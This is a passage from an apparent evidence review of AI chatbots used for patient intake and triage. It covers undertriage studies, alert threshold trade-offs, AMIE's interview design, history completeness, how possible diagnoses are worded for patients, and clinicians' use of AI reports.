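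The results on suicidal thoughts support keeping mental health complaints with staff for now. For one patient, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when test results were left out, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. Only four of 14 texts about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the multiple-choice format had a large effect on the emergency result. They gave the same 60 texts to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, the models undertriaged the four emergency texts in 17% of responses. When the researchers reworded the texts as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer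 the same reworded texts with a single letter.

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss was scored one level too low, but when the researchers read these answers, they found advice to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, for example, the advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check them. Two AI judges had to convert such answers to one of four letters and chose the one for "24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 texts, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to find out or report. A physician who checked a sample considered most of the answers safe and doubted that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately.

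This weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Under every format, most responses to the asthma text without test results were also scored below emergency level. Neither team let the chatbot ask a question and receive an answer, which is the purpose of an intake interview. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with scripted patient replies, and a clinic could run such a test on its own system before opening it to patients.

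*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on respiratory questions. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 of the 50, and Grok 4.1 in 34. A clinic's undertriage rate could therefore change considerably if its supplier switched models.

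In all these tests, the model receives a written case. Sorin and Klang describe a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through fictional medical scenarios. Those who had a language model's help chose no better course of action than the control group. The models sometimes misunderstood the participants, some of whom left out relevant facts. Tuoi Tre News' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026) gives a standard internet search as an example of a method that did just as well.

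### Where patients in Portugal went after the assessment

Cotte and colleagues tracked what 1,470 adults did after using a symptom assessment in the CUF app between November 2023 and October 2024. The assessment was made by Ada Health, a German company. Patients said where they meant to seek care, answered the questions, read a report with likely conditions and advice, and then said again where they meant to go. The app did not show them services they could book until they had given this second answer. The researchers checked medical records for the next 14 days and sent a survey to those who had not visited CUF.

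A third of the patients changed their plans immediately after reading the report. Of the 721 whose later behaviour is known, 59.1% did something other than what they had first planned, including those who had been unsure. More patients saw a primary care doctor than had planned to (42.1% against 16.3%), and fewer saw a specialist (29.8% against 49.7%).

Three senior physicians judged whether each visit was at the right level of care, without seeing the tool's advice or the patient's plans. Among 382 patients who did not go to an emergency department, the original plan was appropriate in 29.8% of cases and the eventual visit in 64.4%. Much of that gain may come from the video consultations and same-day appointments that the app offered after patients read the report. Immediately after reading it, before they saw those options, the share of appropriate plans had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3%.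 The researchers did not record what each patient clicked on, so they treat the result as the effect of the whole service.

The evidence on emergencies is mixed. Of 96 patients who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. The physicians could judge 29 of these 37 and agreed that 27 had not needed emergency care. Total emergency use still rose, from the 13.4% who had planned it to 21.2%, although the paper's discussion section mentions reduced emergency visits. The rise may well have been good for patients, because 54 of the 95 emergency visits that the physicians considered appropriate were by people who had not planned to go.

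The study had no control group, so some patients may have changed their plans simply because they got better or worse. The researchers don't know what happened to 749 of the 1,470 participants, and they could have missed hospital admissions because many CUF patients go to public hospitals when they need to be admitted. According to Ada Health, Cotte, the first author, is also a clinical studies adviser to the company. The study gives good reason to think that a report combined with easy booking changes where people go, but it can't show how many emergencies the tool missed.

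### What an alarm means when emergencies are rare

A clinic choosing an alert rule needs to know the rule's sensitivity (the share of emergencies that set off an alarm) and specificity (the share of other cases that do not). If 1% of 10,000 intakes are emergencies, a rule with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 95 of the 100 emergencies and raise 990 false alarms.

Of 10,000 patients, 100 have an emergency, and the system catches 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 9,900, or 990 patients. Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are real. A nurse who answers them will find no emergency about ten times out of eleven, even though the system catches 95% of emergencies and raises no alarm for 90% of other patients.

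The clinic can change the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the system raises an alarm. The next table compares three thresholds. The figures for the high and low thresholds are invented but show a typical trade-off. The last column assumes that a nurse spends five minutes on the phone for each alarm.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Nurse time |
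|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 98% | 20 | 198 | 29% | 23 hours |
| Middle | 95% | 90% | 5 | 990 | 9% | 90 hours |
| Low | 99% | 75% | 1 | 2,475 | 4% | 215 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more emergencies and adds 792 false alarms, or 53 for each extra emergency. Lowering it from middle to low catches only four more and adds 1,485 false alarms, or 371 for each. The low threshold therefore makes sense only if the clinic considers a missed emergency more than 371 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to accept when the emergency is a possible pulmonary embolism and a false alarm leads only to a five-minute phone call, but much harder if every alarm sends the patient straight to an emergency department.

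Missed emergencies and false alarms harm different people. A patient whose emergency the system misses may die or suffer lasting harm. A false alarm worries the patient, who may also lose a day's pay, and takes up time the nurse could have spent on other patients. If frequent false alarms lead the nurse to skim and overlook one real alarm in ten, the middle setting misses another nine or ten emergencies, raising the total missed from 5 to about 15. Lowering the threshold without adding staff may therefore make the service more dangerous.

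The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on which patients the AI interviews. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care. With that mix, about 90% of the middle setting's alarms would be real. If staff have already sent the obvious emergencies to hospital, as in Boston, perhaps one intake in 1,000 is an emergency, and only about 1% of alarms would be real. The remaining emergencies would also be less obvious, so sensitivity would probably fall too.

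### How AMIE conducts an interview

During the conversation, AMIE keeps a record containing a summary of what the patient has said, a list of possible diagnoses, the gaps in its information and a draft management plan. It updates this record as it goes through five phases.

1. **Intake.** AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It has no fixed script. It chooses questions that would fill a gap or help it decide between the diagnoses on its list.
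3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks further questions to test and revise the list, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. **Delivery of the assessment.** It presents the possible diagnoses and next steps.
5. **Wrap-up.** It checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until she ends the chat. It sometimes changes its assessment at this stage.

Choosing questions this way is efficient, and doctors do much the same, but it can go wrong with the 52-year-old even when every question is reasonable and every answer is true. Suppose she says that she has been breathless for a week, has a slight cough and recently looked after a grandchild with a cold. A system like AMIE puts chest infection at the top of its list, with asthma, heart failure and pulmonary embolism below it. It asks about fever and phlegm, and then whether her ankles have been swollen,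 because heart failure often makes both ankles swell. She says no, because her ankles are fine and she already has her own explanation for the calf. The system records "no leg swelling", treats the question as answered and moves embolism down the list.

The wording of the summary at the end of the third phase determines whether it catches this. If it reads "You have no swelling in your legs", she may reply that one calf is a bit swollen, but if it reads "no ankle swelling", she has nothing to correct. Including the negative answers makes the summary longer but can catch mistakes that a shorter one would miss.

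The Boston data suggest that asking more questions does not help when an interview starts badly. Brodeur and colleagues looked at AMIE's list of diagnoses after each exchange. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the lists were more accurate from the first exchange and improved with further questions. In the other conversations, the lists did not improve. AMIE grew more confident as conversations went on, but its confidence did not indicate whether it was right. The researchers compare this to premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too soon. A clinic therefore shouldn't let the system skip safety questions just because it is confident.

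A fixed question about leg swelling is a safeguard here if the clinic words it well, for example "Is one leg more swollen or painful than the other, even if you think you know why?" The last few words are for people like the 52-year-old. The clinic can search the transcripts to check that the AI asked the question and recorded the answer correctly.

Patients may also need more prompting from software than from a person. *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests* (Mishra, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote about common problems such as headaches and flu-like symptoms. Those who thought an AI would read their reports gave less detail than those who expected a doctor. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers recommend showing people examples of detailed descriptions and asking follow-up questions when something is missing.

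### How complete and accurate the histories are

A fact can be missing from the AI report because the AI never asked about it or because the summary left out the answer. Sorin and Klang point out that these failures need different fixes. Changing the AI's questions helps with the first, and changing how it writes its summaries helps with the second.

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how thoroughly five systems question patients. Four were versions of a chatbot built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Its instructions were either detailed, with a full order of topics and advice to consider several diagnoses, or minimal, and the model either reasoned internally before each question or did not. The fifth system, the Japanese symptom checker Ubie, used fixed multiple-choice questions. Six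 people without medical training played patients from 66 written cases, and three physicians checked what share of the relevant items in each case the system had asked about.

| Part of the history | Detailed, with reasoning | Detailed, no reasoning | Minimal, with reasoning | Minimal, no reasoning | Ubie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 72% | 60% | 61% | 54% | 51% |
| Main complaint | 79% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 63% |
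| Associated symptoms | 80% | 76% | 79% | 76% | 65% |
| Past illness | 93% | 36% | 54% | 46% | 95% |
| Family history | 98% | 7% | 59% | 21% | 4% |
| Social history | 45% | 12% | 19% | 21% | 11% |

The most surprising result is the 7% for family history in the version with detailed instructions and no reasoning. Its instructions listed family history after several other topics, and the researchers ended every chat after 15 questions and answers without telling the model about the limit. Without reasoning, the model tended to stay on the early topics and run out of turns. A clinic that sets a time limit should put questions about the most dangerous conditions first and not rely on the instructions alone. The figures for social history were low at least partly because the detailed instructions covered only smoking and alcohol.

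Even the best version missed more than a quarter of the items. Larger models may do better, and a longer limit would probably help. The percentages count every item equally, so a system could score 95% and still miss the one question about the calf. Coverage was lower for vague complaints. Across all five systems, it averaged 78% for palpitations but 48% for fever.

*PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the summaries that a chatbot built on ChatGPT-4o produced after voice interviews. Researchers without medical training acted out ten invented cases in 30 conversations, each typically with 28 exchanges and a summary of about 150 words. Ten practising physicians rated the summaries an average of 3.88 out of 5 for comprehensiveness and 4.07 for relevance. They rated longer summaries as more useful and comprehensive, but found summaries less relevant when the patient had talked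 more. The abstract also reports a low "hallucination rate", averaging 0.51. It is unclear from the abstract whether this means invented facts per summary or points on a scale, so the figure can't be compared with error rates from other studies.

There is less evidence from real patients. Sorin and Klang describe a pilot in a children's emergency department in which 31 patients or caregivers gave ChatGPT-4 a history while they waited. Physicians rated the summaries favourably but found that they lacked details of previous visits. In a small, non-randomised study at a specialist spine clinic, a chatbot called Spine-GPT produced more complete histories on an 18-item scale. Its task was narrower than it would be in a general clinic, because its patients had already reached the right specialty. In the Boston study, the reviewing physicians found the past medical history inadequate in only two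 of 98 cases and the medication history inadequate in one.

The French comparison, *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, is much larger but narrower in scope. In 942 first consultations with 204 general practitioners, the doctor asked the questions and took notes while Nabla, an AI transcription tool, listened and wrote its own record. The study therefore shows how much of the conversation the doctor and Nabla each recorded, but it doesn't test whether an AI asks good questions.

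Nabla listed 1,046 past operations, compared with the doctors' 468, and 1,683 items of family history other than cancer, compared with their 323. The difference was small for drug allergies (83 compared with 68), which doctors already take care to write down. The doctors kept about half of what Nabla found, including 90% of the drug allergies but only 11% of the family history other than cancer.

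The doctors judged 92% of Nabla's entries reliable, meaning that the patient had reported them and they matched the patient's health problems. For family history other than cancer, they judged 86% reliable. Nobody outside the consultations checked these ratings, and the doctors had volunteered, so they may have been more favourable to AI than most doctors. At 92%, a record with 25 entries would contain two unreliable entries on average.

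## What the patient is shown and what the patient understands

At the end of an interview, a system like AMIE has produced a history and a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinic has to decide how much of this the patient sees before she meets a clinician. It can show her the list, show her only questions to raise at the visit, or wait for a clinician's approval before showing her anything. Whichever it chooses, she has to receive any advice to get urgent help immediately.

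### The case for each choice

A patient who sees the list can prepare. It may remind the 52-year-old of her calf, and she can look up unfamiliar words at home and work out what matters to her, such as avoiding a night in hospital. Autonomy is another argument for showing her the list, since it is about her body and she can't question it if the clinic hides it. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that just before or after seeing a doctor is a good time to use a language model, but he discourages using one to triage emergencies.

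The list can harm patients in ways other than false reassurance. The words "heart failure" may frighten someone who only has a cold, and she will have nobody to ask until her appointment. A patient may also become fixed on one diagnosis and then describe her symptoms to fit it, or resist the doctor's explanation.

The evidence on whether patients become fixed on an AI's diagnosis is fairly reassuring. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people who had used AI to diagnose themselves reported few disagreements between the AI and their doctor and rarely took the AI's side. Most asked for clarification, reread the AI's output in light of what the doctor had said, or consulted another doctor. When the AI and the doctor agreed, participants often treated this as independent confirmation. These are patients' own accounts, though,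 and the agreement is not independent if the doctor started from the same AI's list of diagnoses.

Showing the patient only questions to ask, instead of the list of possible diagnoses, avoids some of the alarm and gives her something to use at the visit. But a question like "Could this be a blood clot?" names a diagnosis and gives her almost as much information as the list would. A more general question, such as "What could be causing this, and which causes are dangerous?", is less frightening but won't remind her of a symptom in her calf that might point to a clot.

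Having a clinician approve everything before the patient sees it, as in the simulated oversight study, guards against wrong suggestions but takes up the clinician's time and makes the patient wait. A patient who doesn't want to wait can type the same symptoms into a chatbot that evening and read a list of possible diagnoses that nobody at the clinic has seen.

### The visit-preparation trial

Tan and colleagues tested something close to the questions-only option. Between November 2025 and May 2026, they randomised 5,960 American adults who used the Google Health app on Android phones. One in five got a control chatbot, and the rest got one of two versions of a structured chatbot. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked the same on screen, and only their hidden instructions differed.

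The control chatbot's instructions told it to respond as it normally would, to stay on health topics and to give no medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. The researchers wanted it to resemble what people get from a chatbot without special prompting. The structured versions had the same ban but also followed a workflow, with most attention to the goals the patient had picked at the start:

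1. Ask about the type of visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history.
2. Describe what is likely to happen, including questions the clinician may ask and tests they may order.
3. Answer general health questions and explain medical terms.
4. Suggest the most important questions to raise, including alternatives and what to do if a treatment fails.
5. Write a summary to take to the visit.

The control chatbot also wrote a summary. One of the two structured versions was meant to keep its replies under 70 words, but both performed similarly and the researchers combined their results. Patients rated 460 conversations immediately afterwards. Three primary care physicians rated 272 completed conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

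| Share of conversations rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | Structured | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patient felt confident of making the most of the visit | 81.4% | 69.6% |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Patient would probably use it again | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Physician found every step safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |
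| Physician found every step appropriate | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| Physician found every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Physician found questions and summary fitted to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |

The differences in safety and appropriateness could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Because the model was the same throughout, the gains must come from the instructions. The structured chatbots were weakest at gathering context, and the physicians rated the context they gathered as comprehensive in only 74.6% of conversations. Tan and colleagues had not designed them to take a full history, and note that a system used to inform clinical work might need to ask more questions.

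Only 1,656 of the 5,960 people started a session. The researchers then excluded conversations that were empty or not about health, that began outside the study's entry point, or that came from ineligible people, leaving 802 people and 866 conversations. The exclusions removed 58% of the control participants who had started and 50% of the others, so the groups may no longer be as alike as randomisation made them. For example, more of the structured group were preparing to see a specialist. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the structured chatbots kept their advantage in preparedness, knowing what to ask and satisfaction, but the other two results were no longer statistically significant.

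Patients finished the preparation in only 500 of the 866 conversations, and dropout was similar in both groups. The 73.8% therefore comes from people who wanted to prepare, started, and then answered a survey. A clinic that sends a link to every patient should expect a lower figure.

The trial offers little evidence about the visits. In a survey two weeks later, only 59 people said they had seen a clinician since the chat. Of these, almost the same share had raised the topics they had prepared in the structured group (33 of 46) as in the control group (9 of 13). Tan and colleagues did not test whether patients had understood what the chatbot explained.

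### What satisfaction surveys miss

Tan and colleagues also compared the patients' ratings with the physicians' ratings of the same conversations and found no significant correlation for any pair of questions. They tested only for correlations stronger than 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Nearly all the estimates fell between −0.3 and 0.3, so a weak relationship could still exist. The physicians also gave most conversations high marks. Every summary in this comparison got 5 out of 5 for safety, so the safety ratings did not vary and could not correlate with any other ratings.

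Even so, a clinic can't rely on satisfaction surveys to check whether its AI gives good medical information. Patients can judge whether the chat was clear and polite and whether they would use it again, which matters, but they usually can't judge what it left out. The 52-year-old might give five stars to an interview that never mentioned her legs. If the clinic pays its supplier according to satisfaction, the supplier has a reason to make the chat shorter and more pleasant, and little reason to add an awkward safety question. Clinicians therefore need to read a random sample of transcripts, including some from patients who gave up halfway, because the physicians in the trial saw only completed conversations.

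Being asked questions may make people less critical of the answers they get. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. This group felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement. They were also more likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about than one on a topic it hadn't. Most participants had said they always or often check details when they use AI.

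The experiment was not about medicine, and people may check more carefully when they are ill. But an intake interview consists almost entirely of questions. If the AI has asked the 52-year-old about her ankles and then writes "no leg swelling", the experiment suggests that she is especially likely to accept this because her legs have already been mentioned.

### Where the right diagnosis gets lost

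The trial with 1,298 members of the public that Sorin and Klang describe shows how little a good model may help its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave British adults ten invented scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

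When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

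On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of chats with users, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. The rate fell by 26 percentage points because users left out facts or the model misread them. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

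At least another 34 points were lost after the right condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these suggestions were right. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A clinic that shows patients a differential diagnosis asks them to make the same kind of choice, usually from a longer list.

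An interview can reduce how much information is lost when patients describe their symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of AI skip this stage, because they start from a case someone has already put into words. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested it with people's own symptoms by randomising 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one, judged against the diagnoses participants reported getting from a clinician. An intake system that asks good questions should therefore lose less information than the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial. But Breda and colleagues measured whether the list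 of diagnoses was right, and a patient can still misread a correct list.

Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in the autumn of 2024, and all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's newer models answer health questions significantly better, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). This is plausible, but newer models may not solve the problem. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models were already so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would be difficult, and that "the problem was interaction with people".

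A newer model could still do better by asking about what the user leaves out and by giving one clear recommendation. Researchers have to repeat the trial with people to find out whether it does. Tests of newer models often have no human participants. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is one example.

Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people in these tests. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario also did not predict how well people would do on it. A clinic can use scripted patients to check that its AI asks about leg swelling, but it needs to test with people like its own patients to find out what they understand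 from the AI's answer.

### Telling good advice from bad

Patients notice some bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 invented chatbot replies about five health problems. Between 62% and 87% of participants accepted each of the ten accurate replies as accurate, and between 11% and 36% accepted each of the five inaccurate ones.

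The differences between the inaccurate replies matter more than the average. Only 11% of people accepted the bad advice about heartburn, but 27% accepted it about chest pain and 36% about a headache with disturbed vision. People were worse at spotting mistakes about the two problems that can be emergencies, perhaps because they have less experience of them. But each problem had only one inaccurate reply, so the differences could also be due to how obvious each mistake was. The researchers, not practising clinicians, decided which replies were accurate.

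Some common safeguards had little effect. Participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Age, self-rated health literacy and earlier use of chatbots made no significant difference to trust, so a clinic can't assume that experienced users will be more sceptical.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The lay sample was small, with an average age of about 25, but the result suggests that adding every caution a doctor would want may make the text harder for a patient to follow.

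People may also trust wrong advice more than they should. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than clinicians' recommendations, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. This seems to conflict with the self-diagnosis study, in which patients rarely sided with the AI. One possible explanation is that those patients had a doctor who could tell them why the AI was mistaken, whereas someone reading a list at home two days before the appointment has no such help.

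Another option is to teach people to be more careful. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, ran a randomised trial of brief health education with 592 Australians who had no university education. After an animation, people rated their intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk problems at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69 after a set of images. The difference in intention is small, and it doesn't show whether people became better at recognising bad advice.

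### Feeling prepared, understanding, remembering and acting

A clinic that wants to know whether its AI helps patients has at least four things to measure, and each needs its own method.

| Outcome | How to measure it | A good result for the 52-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling prepared | Ask her to rate it | She feels ready to see the doctor. |
| Understanding | Ask her to explain the list in her own words | She says that a lung clot is less common than a chest infection but more dangerous, and can start in a leg. |
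| Remembering | Ask again the next day, without the screen | She still knows which symptoms mean she shouldn't wait. |
| Acting rightly | Check where she went, and when | She goes to hospital that day. |

A patient can do well on one of these and badly on another. The 52-year-old could feel fully prepared for an appointment that is two days too late. She could understand the list perfectly and still stay at home because she has nobody to look after her grandchild. She could also go to hospital without understanding anything, because a nurse rang and told her to, and in an emergency that is good enough. Understanding matters more once she has a choice to make, such as whether to accept the bleeding risk of blood thinners.

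The trials cover these outcomes unevenly. Tan and colleagues measured how prepared patients felt. Bean and colleagues measured which action people chose for an invented patient, while Cotte and colleagues tracked where real patients in Portugal went. People in Bean's trial and the Portuguese study may have made the right choice for the wrong reasons.

*No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) is a useful model because the researchers measured comprehension separately from confidence. They randomised 133 patients at a hospital in Split, Croatia, to read either summaries written by ChatGPT-4o or the standard summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The texts were about exercise during cancer treatment and about psychological support. Comprehension was equivalent overall, although the results differed between the two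 topics. Patients who read the AI's text on psychological support were significantly more confident in their decision than those who read Cochrane's. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they might have concluded that patients understood the AI's text better.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence leans towards AI improving clarity and patients' understanding, provided the information is accurate. It also notes that AI answers tend to be longer, which can help or get in the way. But a list of five possible diagnoses, most of which the patient doesn't have, is harder to explain than one known fact.

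Memory gets less attention in these studies. Bean and colleagues' participants had to name conditions after their chats, but this tested their judgement at least as much as their memory. A written list relies less on memory than a conversation does, because the patient can reread it. But it helps only if she knows where to find it and can easily spot the important sentence.

### Two ways to word the same list

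Suppose that the AI has not asked the 52-year-old about her legs, and that its list is chest infection, asthma, heart failure, anaemia and pulmonary embolism. A clinic could show it like this:

> Based on your answers, the most likely causes of your symptoms are:
> 1. Chest infection
> 2. Asthma
> 3. Heart failure
> 4. Anaemia
> 5. Pulmonary embolism
>
> This is not medical advice. Please discuss these results with your doctor.

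She may well read this as "I have a chest infection". She may take the numbers to mean that the fifth item hardly matters, and if she doesn't know what a pulmonary embolism is, she has no reason to connect it with her calf. She can't tell from the list whether the order reflects probability or danger. The last line is advice to talk to her doctor, which she already plans to do in two days. Another reader might notice only "heart failure" and think her heart is about to stop.

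The clinic could also present the same five conditions like this:

> Several things can make you breathless for a week, and your answers can't show which one you have. A chest infection is common. Asthma, anaemia and a heart that pumps less well than it should (heart failure) are also possible. A blood clot in the lung is less common but can be dangerous. It often starts in a leg. **Is one of your legs more swollen or painful than the other, even if you think you know why? If so, go to hospital today. Don't wait for your appointment. Call an ambulance if you faint, have chest pain, cough up blood or find it much harder to breathe.** A clinician has not checked this list yet.

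This version explains why she should look at her calf and what to do about it. It explains "heart failure" and leaves out "pulmonary embolism", a term she doesn't need yet. But it is three times as long, and a tired reader may stop after the first paragraph and remember "chest infection". Some people with an old knee injury will go to hospital unnecessarily. An anxious reader may think about the clot all night even though both her legs are fine. The clinic could put the bold paragraph at the top so that more tired readers see it, but this would frighten more people.

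Percentages would make the list look more precise, but they would mislead if they came from the model's own confidence, which in Boston did not indicate whether AMIE was right. Softer wording, such as "might possibly be", probably won't help much either, because Denecke and Gabarron's participants responded little to tone.

A clinic can compare the two versions cheaply on its own patients. It could show each version, with invented symptoms, to 50 people and ask them which condition is the most dangerous and what they would do that evening. A phone call the next day would show what they remember. The clinic should also ask how worried the text made them, because a version that sends everyone to hospital would do well on the other questions.

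Most of the second version is the same for every breathless patient. Clinicians can therefore approve the safety paragraphs in advance, and the AI can show them as soon as the interview ends. The ranked list is specific to her and can wait until a clinician has read it.

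## What clinicians do with the AI's report: evidence from clinics

A list of possible diagnoses prepared for a clinician only helps if the clinician reads it. In the Boston clinic study, clinicians filled in 60 surveys after seeing patients who had talked to AMIE, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to read the AI report. Simulations with actors rarely expose problems like this. Three studies in working clinics give a better idea of whether clinicians read these reports, how much time the reports save and whether they change clinicians' decisions.

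### How the three studies worked

Brodeur and colleagues ran the Boston study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits in that time, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 began a conversation with AMIE and 100 finished it. The researchers paid participants $25 for the conversation and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow. They paused after the first ten patients to read every transcript, then continued without changing the protocol.

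The study used live supervision, in which a clinician watches the AI's conversation as it happens and can stop it. Seven physicians served as supervisors. They were to stop a chat if someone was in immediate danger, the AI caused the patient serious distress, they saw a potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked. After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient on the same video call to answer questions and correct mistakes. The patient then saw a different clinician, usually a senior physician but sometimes a resident or a nurse practitioner. Every participant talked to AMIE, so the study had no control group.

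Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a primary care doctor first, so the specialist starts with almost no information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot called PreA could supply it. The researchers recruited people in the waiting rooms of two hospitals between February and April 2025 and analysed 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. Patients were randomly assigned to three groups: 691 used PreA alone on a phone, 689 used it with help from a medical assistant, and 689 saw the specialist as usual. PreA ran on a small OpenAI model. Its report contained the history, one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatment. For patients in the control group, the specialist received a report with only their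 age and sex.

In the third study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) looked back at 461 visits from June and July 2024 at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care service in California. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. K Health's software interviewed each patient and suggested a diagnosis and a management plan before the physician took over. According to Brodeur and colleagues, this software combined several machine-learning models with written rules, so its results may not apply to chatbots built on language models. K Health paid for the study, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the one in Boston.

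| | Boston clinic study | Chinese referral trial | Cedars-Sinai study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed | 98 patients | 2,069 patients | 461 visits |
| Compared with | No control group | Patients assigned at random to usual care | No control group; the AI's first advice against the physician's final advice |
| Did clinicians read the AI's output? | In 44 of 60 surveys | Yes, for 15 seconds on average | Unknown |
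| Main measures | Safety stops, quality of conversations, opinions of patients and clinicians | Length of consultation, ratings by patients and specialists | Agreement and quality of advice |

### Whether clinicians read the report

Clinicians in Boston confirmed reading the report before 44 of the 98 visits. They returned no survey for another 38 visits and may have read the report before some of those, so the true share lies between 45% and 84%. The lower half of that range is more likely, because clinicians who skipped the survey may well have skipped the report too.

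Clumsy delivery was part of the reason. The study did not connect AMIE to the clinic's electronic records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Some clinicians also disliked getting it outside their usual time for preparing for visits, because they had to review the same patient more than once. Putting the report in the patient's record should reduce both problems.

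Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by having the specialist look at the report on the patient's phone immediately before the consultation and rate its usefulness. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it, enough time to read about 60 words at an ordinary speed, so they probably looked at the brief summary or the suggested diagnoses and skipped much of the history.

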